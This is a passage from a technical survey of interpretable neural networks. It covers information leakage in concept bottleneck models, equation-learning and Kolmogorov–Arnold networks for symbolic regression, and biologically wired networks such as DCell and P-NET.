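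Even a plain bottleneck without a side channel can pass on more than its concepts mean. The formal definition uses mutual information, $I(A; B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the network's representation of it, and $Y$ the class to be predicted. *Task leakage* occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

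so that the representation reveals more about the class than the true label does. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when it reveals more about some other concept $j$:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Suppose a set of photographs contains equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, all with black wings. The true label for "black wings" is "present" in every photograph, so it carries no information about the species, and $I(C; Y) = 0$. But the network gives every crow a score of 0.9 and every blackbird a score of 0.6. Both scores count as "present", so the concept predictions are 100% accurate, yet the exact score identifies the species, and $I(\hat{C}; Y)$ is 1 bit. If crows also have thick bills and blackbirds don't, the wing score also reveals whether the bill is thick, which is inter-concept leakage.

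A final layer can easily learn to use this. Suppose it computes the log-odds of "crow" as 20 times the score minus 15. A score of 0.9 then gives +3, or a 95% chance of a crow, and 0.6 gives −3, or 5%. If a birdwatcher confirms that a blackbird with a score of 0.6 has black wings and sets the concept to 1, the log-odds rise to +5. The user's input is accurate, but it changes a correct prediction into a 99% chance of a crow.

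Joint training rewards such scores because they improve the final prediction and hardly affect the concept loss. Sequential training doesn't reward them, but $f$ can still use them if they arise by accident, for instance because blackbirds sit in the shade more often, which makes their wings harder to judge. In independent training, $f$ trains only on true labels of 0 and 1, so it never learns that 0.6 and 0.9 indicate different species.

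Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but not all leaks. A network that wrongly reported "absent" for every blackbird would still reveal the species, though that error would show up in the concept accuracy.

### The case against leakage

Leakage became a major topic after 2020. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) showed that continuous concept scores let the final layer use information about other concepts or about the task, according to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed ways to reduce leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) states the objection in its most general form, that training a layer to predict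 concepts doesn't prevent it from carrying other information.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who disagrees with the critics, divides their arguments into three kinds. The first concerns interventions. If a concept value contains hidden information, replacing the value destroys that information, with unpredictable effects, as with the blackbird. The second concerns explanations. A reader who sees "black wings: 0.6" cannot tell why the network predicted a blackbird, because the prediction depends on something other than the wings being black. The third concerns safety, since hidden information may consist of accidental correlations that no longer hold when conditions change.

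De Santis and colleagues give the critics strong evidence. They replaced the concept names with random words and repeated the labelling and training. One method they tested labels each concept only on images of the class it belongs to. With random words, this method reached nearly black-box accuracy on birds, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Learning a "concept" present only in pictures of crows is almost the same as learning to recognise crows, whatever the concept is called.

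Labelling every concept across all classes lowered accuracy for both real and random words. With the paper's own method, real concepts did better than random words when three to five concepts explained each prediction, but the difference largely vanished with ten or more. Even with few concepts, networks trained on random words scored well above chance. High accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a bottleneck uses its concepts as named, particularly if each prediction draws on many of them.

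### The reply: some leakage is necessary

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence begins with incomplete concept lists. If a network must identify reptiles and nobody has included "scales" among the concepts, the named values may not contain enough information for the task. The formal condition for a complete list is

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

which means that once the true concepts are known, the image $X$ adds nothing about the class. Real lists seldom meet this condition, because people cannot foresee every useful concept or afford to label it. A network can then be accurate only if some information reaches the output by another route. In Espinosa Zarlenga's view, designers should control that information rather than try to eliminate it.

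He calls leakage *benign* if it satisfies two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires that the extra part of the representation contain all the information about the class that the concepts lack. *Localisation* requires that a concept's information about the class stay in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a term $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ to the training loss, which is the prediction error after every concept is replaced with its true value. This trains the network to predict well with corrected concepts.

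He tested this on birds with only 22 of the attributes. A hybrid bottleneck with 500 unnamed values, trained with a large weight on $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without a side channel. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the hybrid also did better when it received corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two networks used concepts in the same way by comparing the five largest weights for each species in their final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks with different random starting weights. Without the extra loss term, only 2.0 were the same.

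This is good evidence that the additional training makes the hybrid network respond to its concepts, but weaker evidence that the network is as interpretable as the other one. Five hundred unnamed values with modest weights can together outweigh five with large weights, and here they probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. For many birds, then, the named concepts would not have been enough to get the right answer, and the explanation omits the unnamed values that made up for this. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a network without leakage couldn't explain those cases either, since it would get them wrong. That holds for someone who wants the best available prediction, but a radiologist who needs to know whether the ten listed findings justify a grade may prefer a network that fails when they don't.

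### Correcting only some of the concepts

A user of a network with 50 concepts has 50 values to check, and most users will correct only a few. Partial corrections can make the prediction worse even without leakage. In the simplified knee model, suppose the true narrowing is 2 and the true spur value is 1, which gives a grade of 0.2 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.1. The network predicts a narrowing of 1 and a spur value of 2.4, but the errors cancel out and the grade is still 0.2 + 0.7 + 1.2 = 2.1. If the radiologist corrects only the spur value, the grade falls to 1.4, which rounds to 1 instead of 2. Correcting the narrowing as well brings the grade back to 2.1.

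*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, a correction can increase the expected squared error by any amount. The proof constructs such cases but does not show that they are common. The harm can be unlimited only because squared error has no upper bound, whereas a predicted probability can be wrong by at most 1.

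Their experiments address how common the problem is. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each from the 312 in the bird data and trained three hybrid bottlenecks on every list: one with the ordinary loss, one with $\mathcal{L}_{int}$, and one with $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ and a new term, $\mathcal{L}_{mono}$. The new term penalises any single correction that increases the prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

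Here $\ell_S$ is the error after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded how the average error changed relative to no correction.

| Training | Change in error after all 50 corrections | Worst increase along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ only | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
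| $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{mono}$ | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

With the ordinary loss, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse on average, by 0.0198. The term $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ turned this into a slight improvement, as we would expect from Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. But in 91.2% of the orders, there was still a stage at which the user would have done better to correct nothing. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{mono}$ reduced this share to 51.4% and hardly affected accuracy, which was about 78% for all three kinds of network.

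The harm was frequent but small. The results are averages over many photographs, so they don't show how badly a correction could affect one bird or one patient. The random correction orders may also differ from an expert's, since a radiologist would probably start with the concept that looks most clearly wrong.

Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concept list was less complete, both here and on artificial data where they could control how much the task depended on hidden concepts. This complicates both sides of the dispute, because incomplete lists are the reason for allowing leakage and also the setting where corrections are least reliable. One explanation from Verghese and colleagues is that a correction changes the named values but leaves the rest alone, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training. Such an intervention lacks validity in the sense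 used by Madsen and colleagues.

The results therefore support a narrower version of Espinosa Zarlenga's claim. Leakage need not ruin interventions, but designers have to train models for the corrections that users will make and then test those corrections, not only the case where every concept is corrected.

### Concepts that only look right

A more basic problem with post-hoc bottlenecks is that often nobody has checked their concept values against true labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain why random concepts work so well. Suppose a backbone produces two features, $a$ and $b$, and we define two meaningless "concepts", $c_1 = 2a + b$ and $c_2 = a - b$. Then $a = (c_1 + c_2)/3$ and $b = (c_1 - 2c_2)/3$, so a linear final layer can undo the mixing and classify images exactly as the black box would. With hundreds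 of features, a moderate number of random mixtures can be enough, because the features tend to vary together and so contain fewer independent quantities.

On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random mixtures. To test what the concept values contain, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts they knew. They trained the concept layer with labels from various sources, then compared a final layer trained on the predicted concepts, as usual, with one that applied the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. The second could succeed only if the concept values represented the concepts they were named after. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

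| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned final layer was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With labels from the object detector, concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule did barely better than guessing. The detector seldom recognised these concepts, but any one object lacks most of the possible shapes, colours and textures, so a layer that mostly predicts "absent" is usually right.

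Random errors in the labels did little damage because they averaged out in training. Systematic errors, such as a labelling model marking a boat as present whenever an image contains water, did not average out. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat such errors as a separate problem from leakage, since a concept value can be wrong without carrying extra information. The detector was trained on natural photographs and presumably works better on them than on coloured shapes against a white background, so the 4% is probably an extreme case. But researchers often can't check this because they have no true labels for natural photographs.

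### Penalising leakage directly

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the critics' side and train a network to leak less. It classifies pairs of images and texts, such as a news photograph with the abstract of its article. For each concept, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{leak} = \left[\frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right]^2$$

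where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. A concept that reveals a tenth more of the class information than it should has a penalty of 0.01. They also replace the final linear layer with one that learns a curve for each concept, much like an additive network, so that the concept values don't have to make up for a final layer that is too simple.

Early in training, the value for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but it also differed between articles on food, music and technology. A final layer could use those differences to tell the three topics apart. Later in training, the differences had almost disappeared.

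On four categories of news, the finished network was 97.7% accurate, against 98.5% for the black box. Its task leakage, measured as a share of the class information, was 0.005, compared with 0.388 for a label-free bottleneck. When Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their labels one by one, only their network kept improving in accuracy. A rival with high leakage got worse. This supports the critics' argument about interventions, but low leakage alone was evidently not enough to keep accuracy rising. The independently trained bottleneck also had very little leakage, and its accuracy levelled off and then fell slightly.

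The network lost little accuracy on news, where 195 concepts had to separate only four categories. On 15 bird species, it reached 79.3%, against 91.3% for the black box. A larger backbone raised these figures to 85.3% and 95.8%, still a gap of more than ten points. With that backbone, the independently trained bottleneck leaked less (0.025 against 0.045) but was only 72.3% accurate. The bird results fit Espinosa Zarlenga's view that strict bottlenecks lose accuracy when the concepts don't capture everything the task needs.

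The "true" concept values in these tests came from models that score how well an image or text matches a phrase, not from people. These scores are continuous and can contain information about the class. If the labelling model gave food articles a slightly higher score for "athletic performance" than technology articles, the penalty would treat that difference as part of the concept's meaning, and the network could still use it.

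## Networks that can be read as formulas

A concept bottleneck depends on concepts that people have to name and label. Scientists often start with inputs that already have exact meanings, such as an angle or a speed, and want the equation that connects them. The usual way to find it is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits data or a learned function. Most symbolic regression programs alter and recombine candidate formulas and keep the best ones, but the search time grows very rapidly with longer formulas and more inputs. Some neural networks avoid this search by using recognisable mathematical functions as building blocks, so a person can write the trained network down as an equation.

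### Units for sines and products

*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) introduced the equation learner, which the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) calls probably the first neural network work in this direction. Each layer computes weighted sums, as in an ordinary network, but its units then apply operations common in physics. Some take the sine or cosine of a sum, some multiply two sums, and some pass a sum on unchanged. If training sets nearly all the weights to zero, the network can be written as a short formula.

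Training has three stages. For the first quarter, the network only fits the data. Then a penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them towards zero. This penalty also shrinks the weights that the formula needs, which makes the outputs too small. For the last 5% of training, Martius and Lampert therefore remove the penalty, hold every weight below 0.001 at zero, and let the others adjust to fit the data.

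They train networks with many different settings and choose one that combines a low error on held-out data with few active units. They don't rely on error alone because different formulas can agree closely within the range of the data but diverge outside it. For example, $\cos x$ and $1 - x^2/2 + x^4/24$ differ by 0.00002 at $x = 0.5$, but at $x = 3$ they are −0.99 and −0.13. They prefer the shorter formula, on the principle that the simplest one is most likely to be right.

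In the simplest test, the network had to learn a pendulum's equations of motion from 1,000 slightly noisy examples, with angles and angular speeds between −2 and 2. The table shows typical errors inside and outside that range.

| Network | Within ±2 | Outside it, up to ±3 | Outside it, up to ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary network | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |

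The ordinary network fitted the training range well but failed outside it. The equation learner found the formulas $0.103\,x_2$ and $\sin(-x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the angle and $x_2$ the angular speed. On the scale used in the test, the true formulas are $0.102\,x_2$ and $-\sin x_1$.

Harder formulas caused two kinds of trouble. One target was

$$y = \tfrac{1}{3}\big((1 + x_2)\sin(\pi x_1) + x_2 x_3 x_4\big)$$

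In nine of ten runs, the network learned an approximation containing a cosine, which fitted the data within the training range but not outside it. When Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the available functions, the network always found the right formula. They could do this because they already knew the formula. A scientist with new data would not know which function to remove.

The other target contained the product of $x_2$ and a cosine, which the network replaced with a sum of two shifted waves. This wrong formula needed five active units and the true one at least six, so the preference for short formulas favoured the wrong one. The wrong formula also extrapolated well, because the approximation holds for $x_2$ between −2 and 2, and the test went no further. Good extrapolation is therefore strong evidence for a formula only over the range tested.

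The original equation learner also had no division. On a pendulum attached to a moving cart, whose equations contain fractions, its error just outside the training range was 0.062, compared with 0.018 for an ordinary network. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division units. In every run, the new version found the formula that the original had failed to find, and it found a more complicated one in about half the runs. But it needed 40 data points from outside the training range to choose between candidate networks, and Eureqa, an existing symbolic regression program, did equally well.

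### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

The designer of an equation learner has to decide in advance which functions its units can use. A newer design learns the functions themselves as curves and names them afterwards. It is based on a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of $n$ inputs on a bounded domain can be written as

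$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} H_j\big(h_{j,1}(x_1) + h_{j,2}(x_2) + \dots + h_{j,n}(x_n)\big)$$

where every inner curve $h_{j,i}$ and every outer curve $H_j$ is a continuous function of one variable. A function of two inputs needs ten inner curves and five outer ones. The formula never multiplies or divides two inputs. It only bends single values and adds the results.

The curves in the theorem aren't always smooth. They can be so jagged that no training method could learn them and no reader could understand the function by looking at them, so researchers long considered the theorem useless for machine learning.

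In *KAN* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that smooth curves are often enough if the network can have more layers than the theorem uses. They trained two networks on a function that nests squares inside sines inside an exponential. The one with three layers of curves learned smooth curves, while the one with two layers, as in the theorem, learned wildly oscillating curves and had a higher error.

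### Curves on the connections

In an ordinary network, each connection has a single weight and each unit applies a fixed nonlinear function. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learnable curve on each connection, and its nodes only add:

$$x_j^{\text{next}} = \sum_i h_{j,i}(x_i)$$

Each curve is a spline with coefficients learned in training. A KAN with one layer and one output is an additive model with one curve per input. Further layers let it represent combinations of inputs, for which additive models need pair terms, but make the curves harder to interpret. A curve in the first layer might show how the output of its node depends on temperature. A curve in the next layer takes a sum of earlier curves as its input, and that sum usually doesn't correspond to a named quantity.

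Liu and colleagues turn a KAN into a formula in three steps:

1. They train a network that is larger than necessary, with penalties that favour a few strong curves over many weak ones.
2. They prune the nodes and connections that contribute little.
3. They compare each remaining spline with a library of named functions, such as sine, square and exponential, and replace it with the best match.

In the third step, the program stretches and shifts each candidate $g$ to fit the spline, using the form $a \cdot g(bx + c) + d$. Suppose the data come from $f(x, y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$. A KAN needs only three curves: a sine for $x$, a parabola for $y$, and an exponential for their sum. With $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the first two curves each give 1, the node adds them to get 2, and the last curve gives $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Liu and colleagues also used KANs on research questions in knot theory and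 physics.

### One product, several readings

Multiplication is a simple operation that a plain KAN can perform only indirectly. In the follow-up paper *KAN 2.0* (2024), a KAN trained to multiply two numbers had learned the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2}{4}$$

To multiply 3 and 2, one node computes 3 + 2 = 5 and another computes 3 − 2 = 1. The next curves square these values and divide the squares by four, and the difference between the results is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The calculation is exact, and every curve is a straight line or a parabola, but a reader who sees only the two nodes and their curves could easily fail to recognise a product.

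A KAN can multiply x and y in other ways too. Liu and colleagues found one that used $2xy = (x + y)^2 - (x^2 + y^2)$, and for positive numbers $\exp(\log x + \log y)$ also works. Each formula describes its network's computation perfectly, so all are faithful, but someone who didn't notice that they are equal would take them for different laws. *KAN 2.0* therefore introduces MultKAN, a design that adds nodes that multiply their inputs. A MultKAN trained on the same task used one multiplication node, and its other functions were all straight lines, so the product is immediately visible.

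Two networks can also give readings that really differ. *KAN 2.0* illustrates this with the formula for relativistic mass,

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $m_0$ is the mass at rest, $v$ the speed and $c$ the speed of light. Besides these three inputs, the networks received two quantities that physicists often use, $\beta = v/c$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - \beta^2}$. The shortest correct answer is then $m = m_0\gamma$. With one random seed, which sets the starting values for training, the network needed two curves and reached an error of $10^{-6}$. With another seed, it used three, including one for $\beta$, and the error was $10^{-4}$.

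A likely reason is that $\gamma$ is close to $1 + \beta^2/2$ at low speeds. At a tenth of the speed of light, both are about 1.005, but at eight tenths of the speed of light they are 1.67 and 1.32. *KAN 2.0* suggests that such variation can be useful, since an imperfect solution may still contain an interesting approximation. Here the better network had an error 100 times lower, so the choice was easy. With noisy measurements, the two errors might be nearly the same, and a researcher who trained only one network wouldn't know about the other formula.

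### KANs against ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs fit functions more accurately than ordinary networks. But according to formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a KAN connection that uses a cubic spline with five intervals has 11 learned numbers, compared with one in an ordinary network, and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with two. Comparing networks with the same number of connections would therefore heavily favour the KAN.

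Yu and colleagues instead compared networks with the same number of learned parameters or the same amount of computation. These are their averages:

| Task | KAN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Tables and other standard datasets (accuracy) | 85.96% | 86.16% |
| Images (accuracy) | 77.88% | 85.88% |
| Text (accuracy) | 79.95% | 80.45% |
| Audio (accuracy) | 15.49% | 17.74% |
| Fitting formulas (error) | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |

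KANs were clearly worse on images and better only at fitting formulas. With equal numbers of parameters, they had lower errors on seven of eight formulas, but with equal computation they were better on two, worse on one, and about the same on the rest.

Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks learnable splines in place of their fixed nonlinear functions. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas, so the accuracy advantage seems to come from the splines and not from placing them on the connections. Splines barely helped on images. All the networks were small, with at most five hidden layers, so the results provide little evidence about large image models. Yu and colleagues also measured only how closely a network fits a formula's values, not whether anyone could recover the formula from the network.

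More recent results on differential equations are mixed. In *Symbolic-KAN*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks and a KAN variant with polynomial curves to solve two equations. For a chemical reaction with diffusion, the two designs had hidden layers of about the same size (144 weights or polynomial coefficients each). On a short interval, the KAN variant had a relative error of 0.0008 and the ordinary network 0.15. On an interval twice as long, both failed, with errors of 0.21 and 0.22. For Laplace's equation, which can describe steady heat flow, the ordinary network did better (0.0027 against 0.0088), but it had more than twice as many weights per hidden layer.

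### Why extracting a formula is fragile

The quality of a formula from a KAN depends on the step that replaces the network's curves with named functions. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the standard method, which replaces one curve at a time, often goes wrong.

A short stretch of curve can match several functions. A piece of a cosine looks like a piece of a parabola, and other functions may fit about equally well after stretching and shifting. Small changes in the random seed or the spline can then change which function fits best.

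The other is that the method ignores the rest of the network. Two candidates may fit a curve equally well but have very different effects on the output. If the replacement shifts a sum $u$ by 0.1 and the next curve computes $e^{5u}$, the output is wrong by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The program may later choose unsuitable functions for other curves to compensate, and so move further from the true formula.

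Sovrano and colleagues propose testing each candidate function inside the network. Their program replaces the most important remaining spline with a candidate, briefly retrains the whole network and records the error. After trying every function in the library, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next spline. With their 25 functions and 100 training steps per trial, each spline takes 2,500 steps.

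They also tried a faster version in which every connection starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions. Training adjusts the weights, and the program gradually discards the weaker functions until five remain. It then picks the strongest of these and checks the choice with a short round of trials.

They tested these methods on ten physics formulas from a standard benchmark, varying the size of the network, the strength of the penalty and the amount of pruning. On seven of the ten, a version that tests candidates inside the network had the lowest median error, 63% to 99.8% below that of the standard method. For the relativistic mass formula, for example, the error fell from 0.074 to 0.0013. The largest improvement, from 9.49 to 0.021, was on the friction formula, which is just the product of two inputs. The standard method did badly on it even though the network had multiplication nodes.

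On the other three formulas, replacing curves one at a time worked best, as long as the network used bell-shaped curves instead of splines. At the default settings, the faster version failed in every run on two formulas. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that it discarded the right functions before the weights had settled.

These figures are prediction errors, not the share of runs that recovered the correct formula. A formula can predict well and still be wrong, as the equation learner's shifted waves showed. Sovrano and colleagues judged the consistency of the formulas only qualitatively.

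### Letting the network choose between functions and splines

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, argue that the problem arises during training, before extraction, because ordinary training does not push splines to resemble named functions. They trained a KAN with a multiplication node on $\sin(x)/x$. It predicted accurately, but none of its curves resembled a simple function.

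They measure this with symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of named functions can approximate within a set tolerance. Symbolic fidelity differs from faithfulness, because a network of strange splines is perfectly faithful to the computation those splines perform, but its symbolic fidelity can be zero, as it was here.

In their design, S2KAN, each connection can combine named functions, waves, polynomials and a spline. Every component has a gate that training can close. The training loss is

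$$\frac{1}{2}\log(\text{MSE}) + \beta\,\frac{k \log n}{2n}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $n$ is the number of training cases, $k$ is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and $\beta$ sets the price of complexity. A named function counts as one parameter, and a spline in their main tests counts as 15. With $\beta = 1$ and 800 training cases, keeping a named function pays off if it reduces the squared error by about 0.8%. A spline has to reduce it by about 12%. The network can therefore keep a spline where no named function works, but only if the spline makes a large difference.

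On $\sin(x)/x$, S2KAN reached a symbolic fidelity of 100%. When Bagrow and Bongard then removed $1/x$ from the available functions, one of S2KAN's splines learned its shape almost exactly in three of five runs, while the splines of an ordinary KAN never did.

They also compared the designs on four sets of real measurements. Accuracy is $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. The last column gives the share of active curves that a single named function could match with an error of at most 10% of the curve's variation.

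| Data | Network | Accuracy ($R^2$) | Parameters | Symbolic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wings | KAN | 0.911 | 450 | 14% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 104 | 33% |
| Strength of concrete | KAN | 0.915 | 6,720 | 26% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 76 | 82% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 0.932 | 375 | 13% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 37 | 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 450 | 3% |
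| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 61 | 25% |

S2KAN was much smaller and had higher symbolic fidelity on all four datasets, with small gains or losses in accuracy. But on three of the datasets, at least half of its curves matched no single named function. Symbolic fidelity also doesn't measure how the curves combine. The network trained on the concrete dataset had 61 active curves, and an equation with 61 nested terms is hard to read even if each term is simple.

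The concrete network also shows why a named function need not be meaningful. Concrete generally gets stronger as it cures, but more and more slowly. In one trained S2KAN, the part that contributed most to this prediction took the logarithm of age, as engineers would expect, but then passed the result through two waves. The waves happen to have the right shape over the ages in the data, much as a spline would, and Bagrow and Bongard warn that they don't imply that strength rises and falls periodically.

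S2KAN was less accurate overall than the KAN, but its predictions of how strength changes with age were more sensible. It predicted a loss of more than one megapascal for 9% of 181 recipes, compared with 64% for the KAN. The two networks differed in their training loss and penalties as well as their functions, so this comparison cannot show that the named functions caused the improvement.

Forcing a network towards simple functions can also greatly reduce accuracy. Bagrow and Bongard tested three network shapes on each of ten standard formulas. KANs had errors below 1% of the outcome's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations, and S2KANs did in 23. On $\sin(x^2)\cos(x) - 1$, the largest S2KAN had a median $R^2$ of only 0.80. Sums of two functions could still closely match all its active curves, so high symbolic fidelity is not evidence that the formula is correct.

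### One function per unit

Faroughi and colleagues go further in Symbolic-KAN, which uses no splines. Each unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and applies a mixture of named functions to each. During training, gates narrow the options until every unit uses one sum and one function. The program then fixes these choices and retrains the remaining parameters. The result resembles an equation learner in form, but with unit types selected during training.

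The method worked well on $x^2$, where a two-layer network kept the identity function in one layer and the square in the other, with a relative error of 0.00001. On $\sin(3x)/(1 + x^2) + 0.4\cos(5x)$, the error was 0.008. The network kept sines, a cosine and $1/(1 + x^2)$, which all appear in the original expression, but it also kept a separate square unit and nested the functions in three layers instead of reproducing that expression.

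In another test, it estimated the constants of an oscillator from its motion. The true damping constant was 0.01, and it estimated 0.0099 from a short recording and 0.0093 from a longer one. Faroughi and colleagues had supplied the form of the equations and left only three constants to estimate, although they describe the result as recovering the governing structure.

The equation for a reaction with diffusion is a harder test of readability. Its solution was $\sin^3(6x)$, which can also be written as

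$$\sin^3(6x) = \tfrac{3}{4}\sin(6x) - \tfrac{1}{4}\sin(18x)$$

so one layer with two sine units could represent it exactly. The trained network instead had 24 functions in four layers, partly because Faroughi and colleagues had switched off the pruning of units for this test. Its relative error was only 0.0006, far lower than that of the ordinary network. But the functions in its first layer were a cosine, two exponentials and three squares, and nobody would recognise $\sin^3(6x)$ from the nested expression.

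When Faroughi and colleagues doubled the length of the interval, the chosen functions changed. The first layer now had three sines, a cosine and two identity functions, and 21 of the 24 functions in the network were sines or cosines, up from 13. They see this as progress towards the correct functions as the interval covers more of the solution. That may be right, but the solution was the same on both intervals, and the error was about 16 times higher on the longer one.

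## Networks wired to follow known biology or physics

A formula is readable when it has a handful of inputs, but a tumour can have mutations in any of thousands of genes, and nobody expects a short equation to link them to the course of the disease. Biologists have catalogued many pathways, groups of genes whose products work together on a task such as repairing DNA. Some networks use such a catalogue as a wiring diagram, so that each hidden unit stands for a gene or a pathway. These are often called visible neural networks, and the review *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* lists eleven such methods.

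### Masked weights

An ordinary layer connects every input to every unit. A pathway layer keeps a connection only if the catalogue lists the gene as a member of the pathway. Suppose the "cell cycle" pathway contains genes 1, 2 and 3, and "DNA repair" contains genes 3 and 4. The mask $M$ has a 1 for each membership and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it entry by entry with the weights $W$ deletes the other connections:

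$$M \circ W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \circ \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\-0.5&0.9\\0.4&-0.6\\0.2&1.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\-0.5&0\\0.4&-0.6\\0&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a gene and each column is a pathway. The layer computes $y = f\big((M \circ W)^T x + b\big)$, where $x$ holds the gene values, $b$ is a list of constants and $f$ is a nonlinear function. If genes 1 and 3 have the value 1 and all other genes and constants are 0, the cell cycle unit receives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the DNA repair unit receives −0.6. If $f$ is tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, the units output 0.83 and −0.54. Later layers connect each pathway only to the broader pathways that contain it.

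Gene 1 can never affect the DNA repair unit, whatever the training data contain. If the catalogue wrongly leaves a gene out of a pathway, training cannot add the missing connection. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* describes one design based on the assumption that biologists have already discovered most of the relevant regulatory relationships in other contexts.

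### DCell

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (2018) introduced DCell, a network that takes a list of deleted genes and predicts how well budding yeast grows without them. Its wiring follows a hierarchy of cell components and processes. Each of these subsystems has a group of units, so its state is a list of numbers rather than a single value. The units take input only from the subsystem's children and send output only to its parents.

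The Ideker Lab at the University of California San Diego built DCell and trained it on about 12 million measurements, typically of yeast with two genes deleted. The lab reports that DCell is significantly more accurate than earlier approaches, and the 2018 paper describes the simulated growth as nearly as accurate as laboratory observations. Lin and Lichtarge (2021), in *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies*, conclude from DCell and similar networks that networks wired this way predict at least as well as ordinary ones.

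In DCell, 484 subsystems, or 21% of the total, account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. Even a summary of the whole model would therefore list hundreds of subsystems, although a biologist can trace a single gene deletion through far fewer. DCell models yeast, but in *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018), Ideker says he wants one day to enter a patient's cancer mutations and learn how aggressive the cancer is and which therapy would work best.

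### P-NET

P-NET attempts to assess the aggressiveness of prostate cancer by predicting whether a tumour is primary or castration-resistant, meaning that it has progressed despite treatment that suppresses male hormones. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1,013 tumours, of which 680 were primary and 333 were castration-resistant.

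In P-NET, each gene has three inputs, which record whether it is mutated, has many extra copies or is deleted. These feed into one unit for that gene. Five more layers follow the hierarchy of Reactome, a public catalogue from which P-NET takes 3,007 pathways. The masks leave about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units. Every hidden layer also makes a prediction, and the final output is their average.

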